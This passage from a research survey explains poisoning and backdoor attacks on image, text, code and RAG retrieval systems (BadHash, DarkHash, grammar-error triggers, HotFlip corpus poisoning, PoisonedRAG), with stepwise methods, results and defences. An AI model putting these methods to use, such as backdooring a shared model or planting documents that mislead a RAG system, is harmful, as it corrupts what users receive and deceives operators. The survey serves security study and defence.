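Someone looking through the training images could notice the same square in the corner of 60 yurt photographs. BadHash avoids this by generating a new trigger for each image. One neural network alters a photograph slightly so that its code moves towards that of another category, while a second network is trained to distinguish the altered photographs from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the changes hard to see.

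The poisoned images keep their correct labels, as in CIBA. If the target is spiders, the attacker runs pictures of spiders through the generator, which partly hides the spider behind faint features of the other category. The hashing model learns to associate these faint features with spiders. The attacker can later run a picture of a bird through the same generator, and the search returns spiders.

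Hu and colleagues argue that search needs a stronger backdoor than classification does. A classifier may put triggered images in a group of their own and still give that group the target's label. A search engine returns the images whose codes are nearest to the query's, so a triggered bird picture retrieves spiders only if its code is close to theirs. When they used a clean-label attack designed for classifiers, triggered bird pictures mostly stayed among the birds, whereas BadHash mixed them with the spiders.

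The attacker poisoned less than 1% of the training set without knowing the victim's parameters or exact architecture. For 64-bit codes on ImageNet, t-MAP averaged 89% against CSQ and 86% against HashNet, another hashing method. The triggered queries came from MS-COCO, so the trigger also worked on photographs unlike those used for training. Against models trained on MS-COCO, t-MAP varied more, from 24% to 95% depending on the network, hashing method and target.

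It is unclear whether BadHash or CIBA is stronger. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on yurts, CIBA scored 66.8% and BadHash 63.1%, but when Zhou and colleagues tested both on six other models, each averaged 81%. Comparing scores from different papers is even less reliable. BadNets with wrong labels on 5% of the images reached 99.8% in Gao and colleagues' test on ImageNet and 51.7% in Hu and colleagues'.

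Newer work supports the argument that search is harder to backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026) found that most backdoors for image and image-text models did poorly on retrieval. But its own attack put the attacker's result in the top ten for at least 99.8% of triggered queries on two datasets, even after fine-tuning meant to remove the backdoor.

### Putting a backdoor into a finished model

CIBA and BadHash both need access to the training set, which an attacker may never get if a company trains on private photographs, such as faces. DarkHash needs only the trained model, which the attacker downloads, alters and uploads again.

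1. The attacker collects about 2,000 public images and pastes a trigger, such as a plain coloured square, on a tenth of them.
2. The attacker picks a category among these public images, say fish, and averages the original model's outputs for it. This average is the target.
3. The attacker freezes the model's convolutional layers, the early ones that pick out edges, textures and shapes, so that retraining can't change them.
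4. The attacker retrains the remaining layers, including the one that produces the code.

Retraining minimises a loss with three parts:

(change in the outputs for ordinary images) + (distance between triggered images and the target) + λ · (mismatch in neighbourhoods)

The first part keeps the altered model's codes for images without a trigger close to the original model's codes, so the attacker needs no labels. The second part moves each triggered image towards the target.

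The neighbourhood part of the loss treats the images as a group. Suppose a triggered image has two triggered neighbours, at cosine distances of 0.2 and 0.8. DarkHash subtracts the nearest distance from both, giving 0 and 0.6, then subtracts those results from 2, the largest possible cosine distance. This gives weights of 2 and 1.4, or shares of 59% and 41%. In the ideal group, all the images are copies of the target and equally close, so the shares would be 50% each. Retraining reduces the mismatch, which makes images less likely to stay far from the rest, while the second part of the loss keeps the group near the target. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 15, and the attack was weaker when they removed any of the three parts.

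If the victim's collection contains no fish, triggered queries return whatever the model places near the fish code, and the attacker doesn't know in advance what that is. DarkHash is therefore a poor tool for an attacker who wants a search to return one particular company's products. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 test queries to see which category came up, then measured t-MAP for that category. This is an easier test than CIBA's, which fixes the category before the attack.

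### How well DarkHash works

Zhou and colleagues tested 120 combinations of dataset, network, hashing method and code length. The t-MAP averaged 80% and ranged from 42% to nearly 100%. The average was higher on CSQ (84%) than on HashNet (76%), perhaps because CSQ gathers each category's codes more tightly.

The public images came from ImageNet, as did the victim's training images in 30 of the 120 combinations, which makes those 30 a weak test of whether unrelated images are enough. The other 90 average 78%, so the conclusion holds. When Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10's small photographs as the public images, the average over all 120 combinations was 70%.

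The attack needs very little data. On one CSQ model, t-MAP was 89% with 2,000 public images and 81% with 100. Even images of random noise produced a t-MAP between 43% and 61% on six models, though ordinary precision fell on some of them.

Zhou and colleagues describe the altered models' ordinary precision as comparable to the originals', which is true of many combinations but not all. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and 64-bit HashNet codes, precision fell only from 78.6% to 76.4%. With ResNet-101 in place of AlexNet, it fell from 87.4% to 64.8%, and the largest drop on ImageNet was 28 points. A buyer who compared the model's measured precision with the original publisher's figures would notice drops that large.

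In the six-model comparison, DarkHash averaged 84%, three points more than BadHash and CIBA, even though those two could use the victim's own training data. The lead over CIBA is uncertain because two of CIBA's six entries, for different hashing methods, are identical to two decimal places, and one of them is probably a copying error.

### Who would download the altered model?

DarkHash succeeds only if the victim installs the attacker's copy instead of the original. Hugging Face (2026), the best-known platform for sharing models, reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. An altered copy under a new name would probably have few downloads at first, so the attacker would have to promote it or make it look like an official release.

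Downloading a retrieval model is very common, though. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* describes a July 2026 snapshot in which the most downloaded model overall was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text embedding model. It had 255 million downloads, counted by files fetched rather than separate users. Tampering with a model like that would reach far more victims than distributing a tampered copy, but the attacker would need access to the publisher's account.

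DarkHash applies to image hashing, but altered text retrievers can also do harm. Xu, Hua and Xiao tested them in systems where a language model searches repeatedly before answering. A trigger in the question lowered the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The document collection was unchanged, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

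### What a trigger gives the attacker, and what it costs

The main benefit of a trigger is that an attacker can add it to a thousand different queries without poisoning anything further. In Li and colleagues' attack, by contrast, each set of poisoned images works for only one photograph.

Triggerless attacks can also affect many queries. NIST describes "subpopulation poisoning", which changes a model's predictions for a whole group of similar inputs. Larger groups require more poisoned examples. Clop and Teglia's attack on questions about a medical topic has a similar effect on text search.

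A backdoor has wider reach, but the attacker has to get the trigger into the query. Unless the attacker is the one searching, this is as hard as getting an adversarial query submitted. In face recognition, the trigger can be something the attacker wears, and NIST cites work that used sunglasses and earrings. When other people are searching, the attacker can also choose a trigger that they will include by accident, such as a grammatical mistake. With PADHASH, the attacker has to predict the query but doesn't have to change it.

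An attacker who controls the query could skip the backdoor and send an adversarial query to an untampered model, but that usually means computing new pixel changes for every image. A backdoor's trigger is ready-made, and in DarkHash it can be a coloured square. CIBA's designed patch scored 19% on clean ImageNet models and 75% on poisoned ones, which gives a rough idea of how much the tampering adds.

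### What an investigator can look for

A trigger also gives an investigator something to find. Carlini and Terzis found that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two unrelated photographs was typically about 0.1, but rose to 0.78 on the backdoored model when both photographs carried the patch. Anyone who suspects a particular patch can paste it on a few dozen random images and check whether their embeddings become more similar.

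Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. NIST notes that methods for reconstructing triggers generally assume a fixed pattern, which BadHash doesn't have. It also cites research showing that defenders can't tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Both are patterns that reliably go with one category, which is what training is supposed to find.

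The queries in a PADHASH attack share no common pattern to look for. But an investigator would get the target photograph from a user's complaint, and NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a known failure back to the training examples that caused it.

The same tracing would fail at a company that had installed a DarkHash model, because the company's own data are clean and the evidence is in the model file. If the original model is still available, comparing the two would show identical convolutional layers and altered later ones. Without the original, the investigator has to look for the trigger in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports some success at this with language models. With a clean fine-tuned model for reference, editing out the most likely trigger token lowered the attack's average success rate from 100% to 14% across 17 models.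 An image patch would probably be harder to find this way, because a language model has a fixed list of tokens to check, while a patch can be any arrangement of pixels.

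## What if users set off a backdoor by accident?

Some backdoors have a trigger that people type in ordinary searches, such as a grammatical mistake or a common word. The person searching is then the victim, as in PADHASH, and nobody has tampered with the query. The attacker doesn't have to predict the query, because any query containing the trigger activates the backdoor.

### A backdoor set off by bad grammar

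In *Whispers in Grammars* (2024), later renamed *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, Long, Deng and colleagues planted such a backdoor in the kind of two-encoder text retriever Karpukhin and colleagues designed. The attacker never sees the model but can alter part of the training set and add passages to the collection.

1. The attacker compiles a list of realistic errors from essays by learners of English, annotated with 27 kinds of mistake. The list has 1,037 entries, such as replacing "the" with "a" or leaving it out.
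2. The attacker adds errors to a fifth of the training pairs, in both the question and the passage that answers it. One altered question reads "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" Its passage still describes that film, so the pairing stays correct and this is a clean-label attack.
3. The operator trains the retriever in the usual way.
4. The attacker adds errors of the same kinds to 10,000 other passages and plants them in the collection of 21 million.
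5. A user makes a mistake in a question, and the retriever ranks some of the planted passages near the top, whatever they are about.

In the paper's illustration, someone who asks how tall "the actors who plays Hagrid" is gets an advertisement for a fringed skirt.

The retriever learns this from the contrastive loss, which raises the score of each question's own passage. The poisoned pairs cover many subjects, but in all of them a question with errors goes with a passage with errors. The encoders can lower the loss on all these pairs at once by recording errors in the embedding. Suppose one number in the embedding is 2 for a question with errors, 1.5 for a passage with errors and 0 for text without any. The inner product then gains 2 × 1.5 = 3 when both contain errors and nothing otherwise. The skirt advertisement gets 3 extra points from a badly written question on any subject and none from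 a well-written one. (A real model would probably spread this over many numbers.)

Long and colleagues tested the attack on five sets of questions. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top five, and how often the right passage did for clean queries.

| Question set | Planted passage, queries with errors | Planted passage, clean queries | Right passage, clean queries (before → after poisoning) |
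|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 52.2% | 1.5% | 33.5% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 41.9% | 0.8% | 70.5% → 71.1% |
| Natural Questions | 18.9% | 0.5% | 68.5% → 67.4% |
| WebQuestions | 12.5% | 0.3% | 59.5% → 59.7% |
| CuratedTREC | 8.8% | 0.4% | 69.9% → 68.9% |

On SQuAD, a query with errors was more than twice as likely to return a planted passage as the correct one, which reached the top five only 23.0% of the time. Long and colleagues don't explain why the attack's success varies so much between the datasets. Question length may matter, because they put errors in about a tenth of the words, so longer questions contain more errors.

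An untampered retriever might also favour badly written passages when the question is badly written, but the table doesn't include that comparison. Long and colleagues report it only for another retriever, Contriever. Poisoning raised the share of queries with errors for which a planted passage reached the top five from 1.6% to 8.9%. For the top 25, the share rose from 8.9% to 35.5%. The training therefore accounts for most of the effect, but not all of it.

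### Two poisoning rates

The abstract gives the poisoning rate as 0.048%, which is the poisoned share of the collection (10,000 of 21 million passages). The attacker also poisoned 20% of the training set, or about 14,000 of SQuAD's 70,100 training questions. PADHASH's rate of 0.05% is a share of the training set, so it should be compared with the 20%, not the 0.048%. By that measure, the grammar attack needed a rate 400 times as high.

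A fifth is a large share of a training set to control, but it can be a small number of examples. WebQuestions has only about 2,400 training questions, so a fifth is about 480. The lowest share that Long and colleagues tried was 5%, and the attack generally succeeded more often as the share rose.

The share of planted passages in a collection also doesn't fully predict how often queries retrieve one. In a smaller test on WebQuestions, the researchers planted 100 passages among 210,000, the same 0.048% share as in the full collection. A planted passage reached the top 25 for 11.8% of queries with errors, compared with 26.7% in the full collection. The number of planted passages evidently matters too, probably because a larger set is more likely to include one that suits the question.

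The planted text doesn't have to resemble the rest of the collection. When Long and colleagues used 100 film reviews instead of Wikipedia passages in the smaller test, the success rate rose slightly, to 14.5%. But the attacker can't choose which planted passage a particular user sees, and a reader would often notice that the passage has nothing to do with the question.

### Why near misses make the retriever more vulnerable

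A retriever can train on *hard negatives*, wrong passages that share keywords with the question, as well as on the answers to other questions in the batch. Researchers use them to teach the model finer distinctions, but hard negatives also made the grammar backdoor much stronger.

The table gives results for WebQuestions with different mixtures of wrong passages. For two rows, Long and colleagues excluded the poisoned passages from the wrong answers.

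| Wrong passages for each question | Queries with errors: top 5 | Queries with errors: top 50 | Clean queries: top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 3.5% | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| 127 from the batch, poisoned ones excluded | 8.4% | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 near misses | 10.3% | 32.9% | 3.9% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 near misses, poisoned ones excluded | 50.1% | 72.7% | 22.0% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 near misses | 12.5% | 35.3% | 3.7% |
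| 128 near misses only | 59.9% | 82.7% | 40.9% |

Long and colleagues attribute this to near misses coming mostly from clean data. If a fifth of the training pairs contain errors, about 25 of the 127 passages from a batch do too. A question with errors is therefore compared with many wrong passages that also have errors, and training pushes it away from them. When all the wrong passages are near misses, almost none have errors for training to push the question away from.

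The rows with exclusions support this explanation but show that it is only partial. Excluding poisoned passages raised top-five success from 10.3% to 50.1% when the mixture included near misses, but only from 3.5% to 8.4% when it didn't.

The rest probably comes from how hard it is to tell the passages apart by subject. Suppose a question and its right passage contain errors, and two wrong passages don't. If the wrong passages are on nearly the same subject, all three might score 2, for a loss of 1.10. Learning to add 2 points for matching errors raises only the right passage's score, to 4, and cuts the loss to 0.24. If the wrong passages are about other subjects and score 0, the loss is already 0.24, and the same 2 points only cut it to 0.04. If one of those wrong passages also contains errors, it gets the 2 points too, and the loss is 0.14. Errors therefore help the model most when the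 subject isn't enough to identify the right passage and no wrong passage contains errors.

Training only on near misses also makes the attack less selective. With that training, a planted passage reached the top 50 for 40.9% of clean queries. Mixed batches teach the model to score passages with errors low for clean questions, because such passages appear there as wrong answers, but they rarely do when the batch has only near misses. An operator who checked only whether the right passage turned up would still see nothing wrong, because that passage was in the top five for 60.2% of clean queries, slightly more often than with the untampered model.

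Karpukhin and colleagues used both kinds of wrong passage, so the last row is an extreme case. The mixed rows are a better guide to an ordinary retriever.

### Common words in code search

In code search, a programmer describes a task and the engine returns code that does it. The engine's model usually learns from functions paired with their comments, which stand in for queries. Much of this data comes from public repositories, which anyone can publish.

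Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed how to exploit this in *You See What I Want You to See: Poisoning Vulnerabilities in Neural Code Search*, which is unrelated to Xiao and Wang's paper of the same main title. They chose a common word, "file", and added a marker to the code in every training pair whose comment contained it. The marker was a logging loop that never runs, so the code still did what its comment described. After training, the attacker adds the marker to flawed code in the collection, such as a function that forgets to close a file. A programmer whose query contains "file" should then see the flawed code higher in the results.

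In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a less conspicuous marker, a short suffix on a function or variable name. They picked suffixes that already occur in code for the chosen word but rarely in code for other common words, and these worked much better than random ones.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BadCS*, tested plain data poisoning as a baseline for a stronger attack of their own. They added a rare keyword and a marker to randomly chosen pairs, and reported that the marked code hardly ever reached the top five.

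In each study, the marked code started about halfway down the list. The table shows its average position afterwards, as a percentage of the list's length, and how often it reached the top five. BiRNN is an older recurrent network, and CodeBERT is a transformer pretrained on a large amount of code.

| Test | Model | Keyword | Average position | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | BiRNN | file | 4.4% | 73.0% |
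| Wan and colleagues | Transformer | file | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Wan and colleagues | CodeBERT | file | 29.1% | 0% |
| Same attack, repeated by Sun and colleagues | CodeBERT | file | 34.2% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues, suffix | CodeBERT | file | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Plain poisoning in Qi and colleagues | BiRNN | pyx2obj | 41.3% | 0.04% |
| Plain poisoning in Qi and colleagues | Transformer | pyx2obj | 33.7% | 0.02% |
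| Plain poisoning in Qi and colleagues | CodeBERT | pyx2obj | 7.6% | 4.1% |

The studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. All three found that plain poisoning can move code a long way up CodeBERT's list, but rarely from the middle to the top five. They disagree mainly about BiRNN, where one study reported a success rate of 73% and another 0.04%.

### Why did the same attack work on one BiRNN and not the other?

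Both studies altered roughly 25,000 training pairs, so the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Qi and colleagues attribute their weak results to the overlap in meaning that already exists between a query and its code. If both mention strings and numbers, the model can match them without learning anything about the keyword and the marker. To test this, they paired queries with code as unrelated to them as possible. Success rose from 0.04% to 92.9% on BiRNN and from 0.02% to nearly 100% on the Transformer. Wrong captions helped in image search for a similar reason.

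This is good evidence about why correct pairs make weak poison. But Wan and colleagues also used correct pairs, so overlap in meaning can't explain why their attack succeeded.

The choice of keyword probably matters. Code described with the word "file" tends to handle files, so the marker could become one more sign of file-handling code. Qi and colleagues scattered a meaningless keyword over unrelated pairs, which would leave a weak model no other clues for learning the link. CodeBERT can already recognize file-handling code, so the marker may add little for "file" and more for an unfamiliar word. This would fit the reversal of the pattern between the two studies.

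The two BiRNN models also differed greatly in quality. Before the attack, Wan and colleagues' model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.19, and Qi and colleagues' had 0.59. This score is 1 if the right code always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The models may have searched different lists, which would affect the scores, but a model that is bad at matching meaning is more likely to rely on a marker. Wan and colleagues also trained their model for 40 passes through the data, compared with 10 for Qi and colleagues' model.

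Nobody has separated these explanations, though running plain poisoning with both "file" and "pyx2obj" on the same BiRNN would help a lot. Qi and colleagues tried "file" and other common words, but only with their full attack, which succeeded at least 98% of the time with every word on BiRNN and the Transformer. That attack also changes the training procedure, so an attacker who can only contribute data couldn't carry it out.

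### Marking every example

Wan and colleagues' 73% also depends on marking every training pair that contains "file", which would be hard to do. Those pairs made up 6.2% of the training set. When they marked only three-quarters of them, success on BiRNN fell to 11.1%, and when they marked half, it fell to 3.0%. The model can treat unmarked code as wrong if every correct answer to a "file" query has the marker, but not if many correct answers lack it.

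The attacker publishes poisoned repositories and uses fake accounts to make them look popular. This adds marked code but leaves everyone else's code unmarked. To supply even half of the "file" pairs, the attacker would have to contribute as many as all other programmers combined.

The same applies to Sun and colleagues' poisoning rates, which range from 5.1% for "data" to 11.9% for "return" and again cover every pair containing the word. At these rates, the suffix moved code on average from 47% to 11% of the way down the list, and 1.6% of attempts reached the top five.

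They also tested a more realistic starting point, the snippet in 11th place, because an attacker can write code that suits the query and already ranks fairly high. The suffix moved the snippet into the top ten 78.8% of the time and the top five 40.1% of the time, compared with 64.9% and 20.8% for Wan and colleagues' marker. The top-five figures are more informative, because code in 11th place has to gain only one place to reach the top ten. It would help to know how often the same renaming moves code up on an untampered model.

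### How often would people trigger it?

A common trigger reaches more people but is more likely to reveal the attack. Long and colleagues had no data on errors in searches, but they conclude that such errors are probably common, citing figures of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts.

If that is right, the grammar backdoor may not be very stealthy. At the email rate, and if mistakes occur independently, about two-thirds of eight-word queries would contain at least one mistake. On Natural Questions, a planted passage reached the top five for 18.9% of queries with errors, so about 13% of all searches would return a planted passage. Users would notice, even if the operator's edited test questions revealed nothing. The figure could be much lower, since the mistakes in emails include kinds that the backdoor wasn't trained on. Long and colleagues also generated their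 test errors by the same method as their training errors, so it is unclear how often real users' mistakes would trigger the backdoor. People writing in a second language would probably be affected most.

A single-word trigger gives the attacker more control. Xu, Hua and Xiao collected 90 unmodified questions that contained their trigger, "author", and compared answers from the original and altered retrievers. The F1 score fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points, depending on the retriever and the set of questions. Inserting the word deliberately did about as much damage. In two other samples of 1,000 questions each, 8 and 30 contained the trigger naturally. If 8 questions in 1,000 each lost 16 points, the overall average would fall by only 0.13 points, which an operator could easily put down to chance.

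Developers might set off a code-search backdoor more often. Qi and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer makes 12 code searches per working day. If the trigger word "file" is as common in those searches as in the training comments, each developer would set off the backdoor about four times a week.

### Does a backdoor still need a modified query?

A backdoor responds to any query with a particular feature, regardless of how the feature got there, so users can set it off themselves without an attacker modifying their queries. In the attacks covered so far, the trigger ranges from something nobody would type by chance to a single photograph.

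| Attack | What sets it off | Who supplies it | Could the user leave it out and ask for the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToxicTextCLIP*, word trigger | The word "zx" | The attacker | Yes |
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical errors | The user | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues | The word "file" | The user | Usually, with a synonym |
| Clop and Teglia | A medical topic | The user | No |
| PADHASH | One photograph | The user | No |

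The last column is a more useful way to separate backdoors from triggerless poisoning. Many queries can share a trigger, and it can usually be removed without changing what the person wants. For example, when Long and colleagues had a chatbot paraphrase the queries that contained errors, planted passages came up as rarely as they did for clean queries. PADHASH's dog photograph has no such part to remove, and the attack isn't meant to affect other dog photographs.

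Clop and Teglia's medical topic falls between the two, because many queries can share it but none of them can leave it out.

A backdoor that users set off by accident resembles triggerless poisoning in the risk it poses to them, because neither requires the attacker to reach the person searching. But someone investigating a complaint can treat it like other backdoors, by correcting the query's grammar or replacing a word, then searching again to see whether the results recover.

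## Is adding documents to the searchable collection the same kind of attack?

Adding documents to the searchable collection is a different kind of attack from poisoning the training set, although many papers call both "poisoning". Poisoned training data changes how the model searches, whereas a planted document changes the collection being searched.

The newer use of "poisoning" has spread because of RAG. A chatbot that looks up answers in Wikipedia or on the open web reads text that anyone can publish, so an attacker can influence it without access to its training data. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) treats planting text as the standard form of poisoning and says attacks that modify the retriever are often unrealistic.

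Because the model is unchanged, a planted document affects searches only while it is in the collection, and it has to appear in the results itself. In PADHASH, by contrast, the unwanted images returned can be genuine ones the operator already had. A planted document gives the attacker full control over what the user sees, but it is also evidence of the attack for anyone who investigates the bad result.

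The exception is a collection that the operator later trains on, where a planted item can also corrupt the model. To corrupt a text retriever this way, a planted passage would first have to be paired with a question, which might happen if the operator builds training pairs from the results people click on. The grammar-error attack doesn't rely on this, because its attacker poisons the training pairs as well as planting passages.

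### One passage for many questions

Much of the later work builds on an attack from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Earlier attackers had edited a passage to rank higher for one question or a few. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that would rank highly for questions the attacker had never seen.

1. The attacker collects sample questions and groups those with similar embeddings.
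2. For each group, the attacker starts from a random passage in the collection, 50 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. The attacker picks one token at random and estimates which replacement would most raise the passage's average score for the group.
4. The attacker makes the best replacement and repeats the process for 5,000 steps.
5. The attacker adds the finished passages, one per group, to the collection.

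For a group of n questions q₁, …, qₙ, the attacker is looking for the passage a that maximises

(1/n) Σ E_Q(qᵢ) · E_P(a)

where E_Q and E_P are the encoders for questions and passages. Grouping helps because a single passage can't be close to every subject at once.

The attacker chooses replacements with HotFlip, a method from 2018. Each token enters the network as an embedding, and the gradient gives the direction to move that embedding to raise the passage's score fastest. The dot product of this gradient with another token's embedding estimates how good a replacement that token would be, so one matrix multiplication ranks the whole vocabulary. The estimate is rough, so the attacker tests the best candidates before choosing one.

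The finished passages are mostly gibberish. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the experiments in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, and one of their passages includes the words "toilet expertise prologue werewolves seasonal unusual extinction judgment". The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for test questions from Natural Questions. DPR is the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues.

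| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, was by far the easiest target. The other retrievers were trained on labelled question-passage pairs and were harder to attack, but the attack's success rate passed 50% on them too with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. The result was striking in 2023 because it showed that a tiny share of a large collection could disrupt most searches.

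The reproduction mostly agrees with the original. The main exception is the fine-tuned Contriever, where one passage worked for 48.4% of questions in the reproduction but 0.5% in the original. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspect a misprint in the original paper.

They also cut the time to make a passage from four hours on one graphics processor to 15 minutes, so 500 passages would take 125 hours instead of 2,000. Much of the saving comes from comparing the passage with the group's average embedding instead of with each question. In principle, this gives the same average score, because the average of several inner products equals the inner product with the average. For example, if two questions have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 4) and the passage has (3, 1), the two scores are 6 and 4, which average 5. The average question embedding is (1, 2), and its score with the passage is also 5.

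### Why some retrievers are easier to fool

An inner product depends on the lengths of the two embeddings as well as the angle between them, so a passage with a very long embedding can score well with almost any question. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas found this on Contriever, where planted passages had a typical length of 8.51 and ordinary ones 1.69. Suppose an ordinary passage answers the question and has a cosine of 0.8 with it, while an irrelevant planted passage has a cosine of only 0.2. For a question embedding of length one, the ordinary passage scores 0.8 × 1.69 = 1.35 and the planted one scores 0.2 × 8.51 = 1.70, so the planted passage ranks higher.

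On Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the embeddings of planted passages were only 8% longer than those of ordinary passages. To rank highly, they had to match the direction of the question's embedding, which is harder to do for many questions at once. Zhang and colleagues also found that systems that rank by inner product are more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

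The reproduction also tested an attacker who has no sample questions and aims the passages at the average of the stored documents. On Contriever, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection was enough to reach the top 20 for over 80% of questions. That is about one passage in the smaller of the two test collections, which has 8,674 documents. The same attack barely affected DPR or Dragon+.

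The attacker does need to target the right model, because passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another. In the reproduction, most of these success rates were 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues also found that the passages had no effect on the keyword method BM25. This is an obstacle when the operator keeps the choice of retriever secret, but many operators use public models that an attacker can download.

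The percentages also overstate the attack's success, because a person who sees one line of gibberish among 20 results will probably skip it. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage begin with a conspiracy theory in plain English, ten passages reached 59.6% of questions on Contriever, compared with 98.1% without that constraint.

### Being retrieved and being believed

In RAG, a planted document works only if the retriever returns it and the language model then repeats its claim. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, uses a separate piece of text for each step, one to get the document retrieved and one to support the false answer.

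An attacker who can't see the retriever copies the target question into the first piece. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the planted document might repeat it and then state, in the style of an encyclopedia, that the CEO is Tim Cook. This works on many retrievers because a question is close to a copy of itself. An attacker who can read the retriever's parameters can use HotFlip for the first piece instead. Some papers call the first piece a "trigger", but it is in the document, and the user's question is unchanged.

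PoisonedRAG therefore requires different knowledge from Zhong and colleagues' attack. The attacker needs to know the question, or something close to it, but in the attack's simplest form doesn't need to know the model.

Zou and colleagues planted five documents per question and succeeded more than 90% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues tested the simple version of this attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time. Planted documents filled over nine-tenths of the places in the results, but the model often gave an answer other than the attacker's. Planting an instruction to give the false answer, instead of evidence for it, raised success to 94%.

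### More correct documents, shorter pieces and a second check

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on ten versions of those sets with extra documents that correctly answered the target questions. The table shows how often three of the attacks produced the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Original collection | More correct documents | Many more correct documents |
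|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

For most questions, only one of the top five documents retrieved from the original collection is correct, so planted ones easily outnumber it. Adding correct documents pushes planted ones out of the results and gives the language model better evidence. CorruptRAG-AK held up best because each of its planted texts is designed to be as persuasive as possible.

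Zhang and colleagues suggest enriching the collection with extra correct answers as a simple defence. That may be practical for a company that knows which few questions matter most, but no one can write extra answers to every question an attacker might choose. The result is more useful for judging which questions are at risk. A false claim about a small company may have almost no accurate accounts to compete with, unlike one about a famous event.

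The benchmark also tested most attacks on a simpler system than many operators run. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added two common steps. *Chunking* cuts each document into short pieces before the system computes embeddings, and a *reranker*, a slower second model, reorders what the retriever finds. Chunking can separate the text that gets a planted document retrieved from the text that carries the false answer. The reranker favours pieces that answer the question by themselves, so it tends to reject the separated pieces.

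Across three question sets and six language models, three older attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time with a retriever alone, but 12% to 37% of the time with chunking and reranking.

Nie and colleagues later overcame this protection with an attack called CRCP, which makes each short stretch of a planted document relevant, readable and misleading on its own. It optimises the text against several chunk sizes and a stand-in reranker, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time against the full system. A version optimised only for retrieval succeeded about 14% of the time, so most of the gain comes from also optimising for the later steps.

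The older attacks may do better in practice than these figures suggest. The chunks were 128 to 512 characters long, or roughly 20 to 80 words, and longer chunks are more likely to keep a planted document whole. The best piece of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept about a third of the document's similarity to the question with 128-character chunks, and about 70% with 512-character chunks.

### Planting an image for a text search

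The same approach works on systems that return images for a typed description. Most earlier attackers had to know the exact wording of the search. In *Poison once, fool many*, published online in December 2025, Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues tested Collisio, an attack that plants one image to target many wordings of the same request.

The attacker writes one likely query and generates variations on it, using synonyms, a language model or captions of images that the system already returns. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of any image to raise its total similarity to these texts. Zhong and colleagues use the same objective but change tokens instead of pixels. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the image still looks normal.

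Tests on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, changed pixel values by at most 4 out of 255. On one version of CLIP, an image made for a single query ranked first for 89.2% of differently worded queries. Adding 15 captions of returned images raised this to 94.0%. The attack was less effective on BLIP-2, a more accurate model. There, the planted image ranked first 85.2% of the time when the attacker knew the exact query, but 31.0% when the wording differed and 38.6% with the best set of variations. It still reached the top five in over 80% of searches.

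These searches covered only 1,000 images, and success on BLIP-2 was lower with 5,000. Lazzaro and colleagues report that adversarially trained models and JPEG compression, which can remove fine pixel changes, substantially reduce the attack's success, with some loss of accuracy.

### Removing the words that cause the match

One obvious defence is to reject text with high *perplexity*, which means text that a language model predicts poorly. This works well on HotFlip's gibberish. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured an average perplexity of 143 for ordinary documents and 989 for ones that HotFlip had altered for Contriever. But documents with a copied question scored 119, so by this measure they looked more natural than genuine ones. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a perplexity filter lowered PoisonedRAG's success only from 62% to 60%.

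Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences against an attacker who takes an irrelevant document and adds text to get it retrieved.

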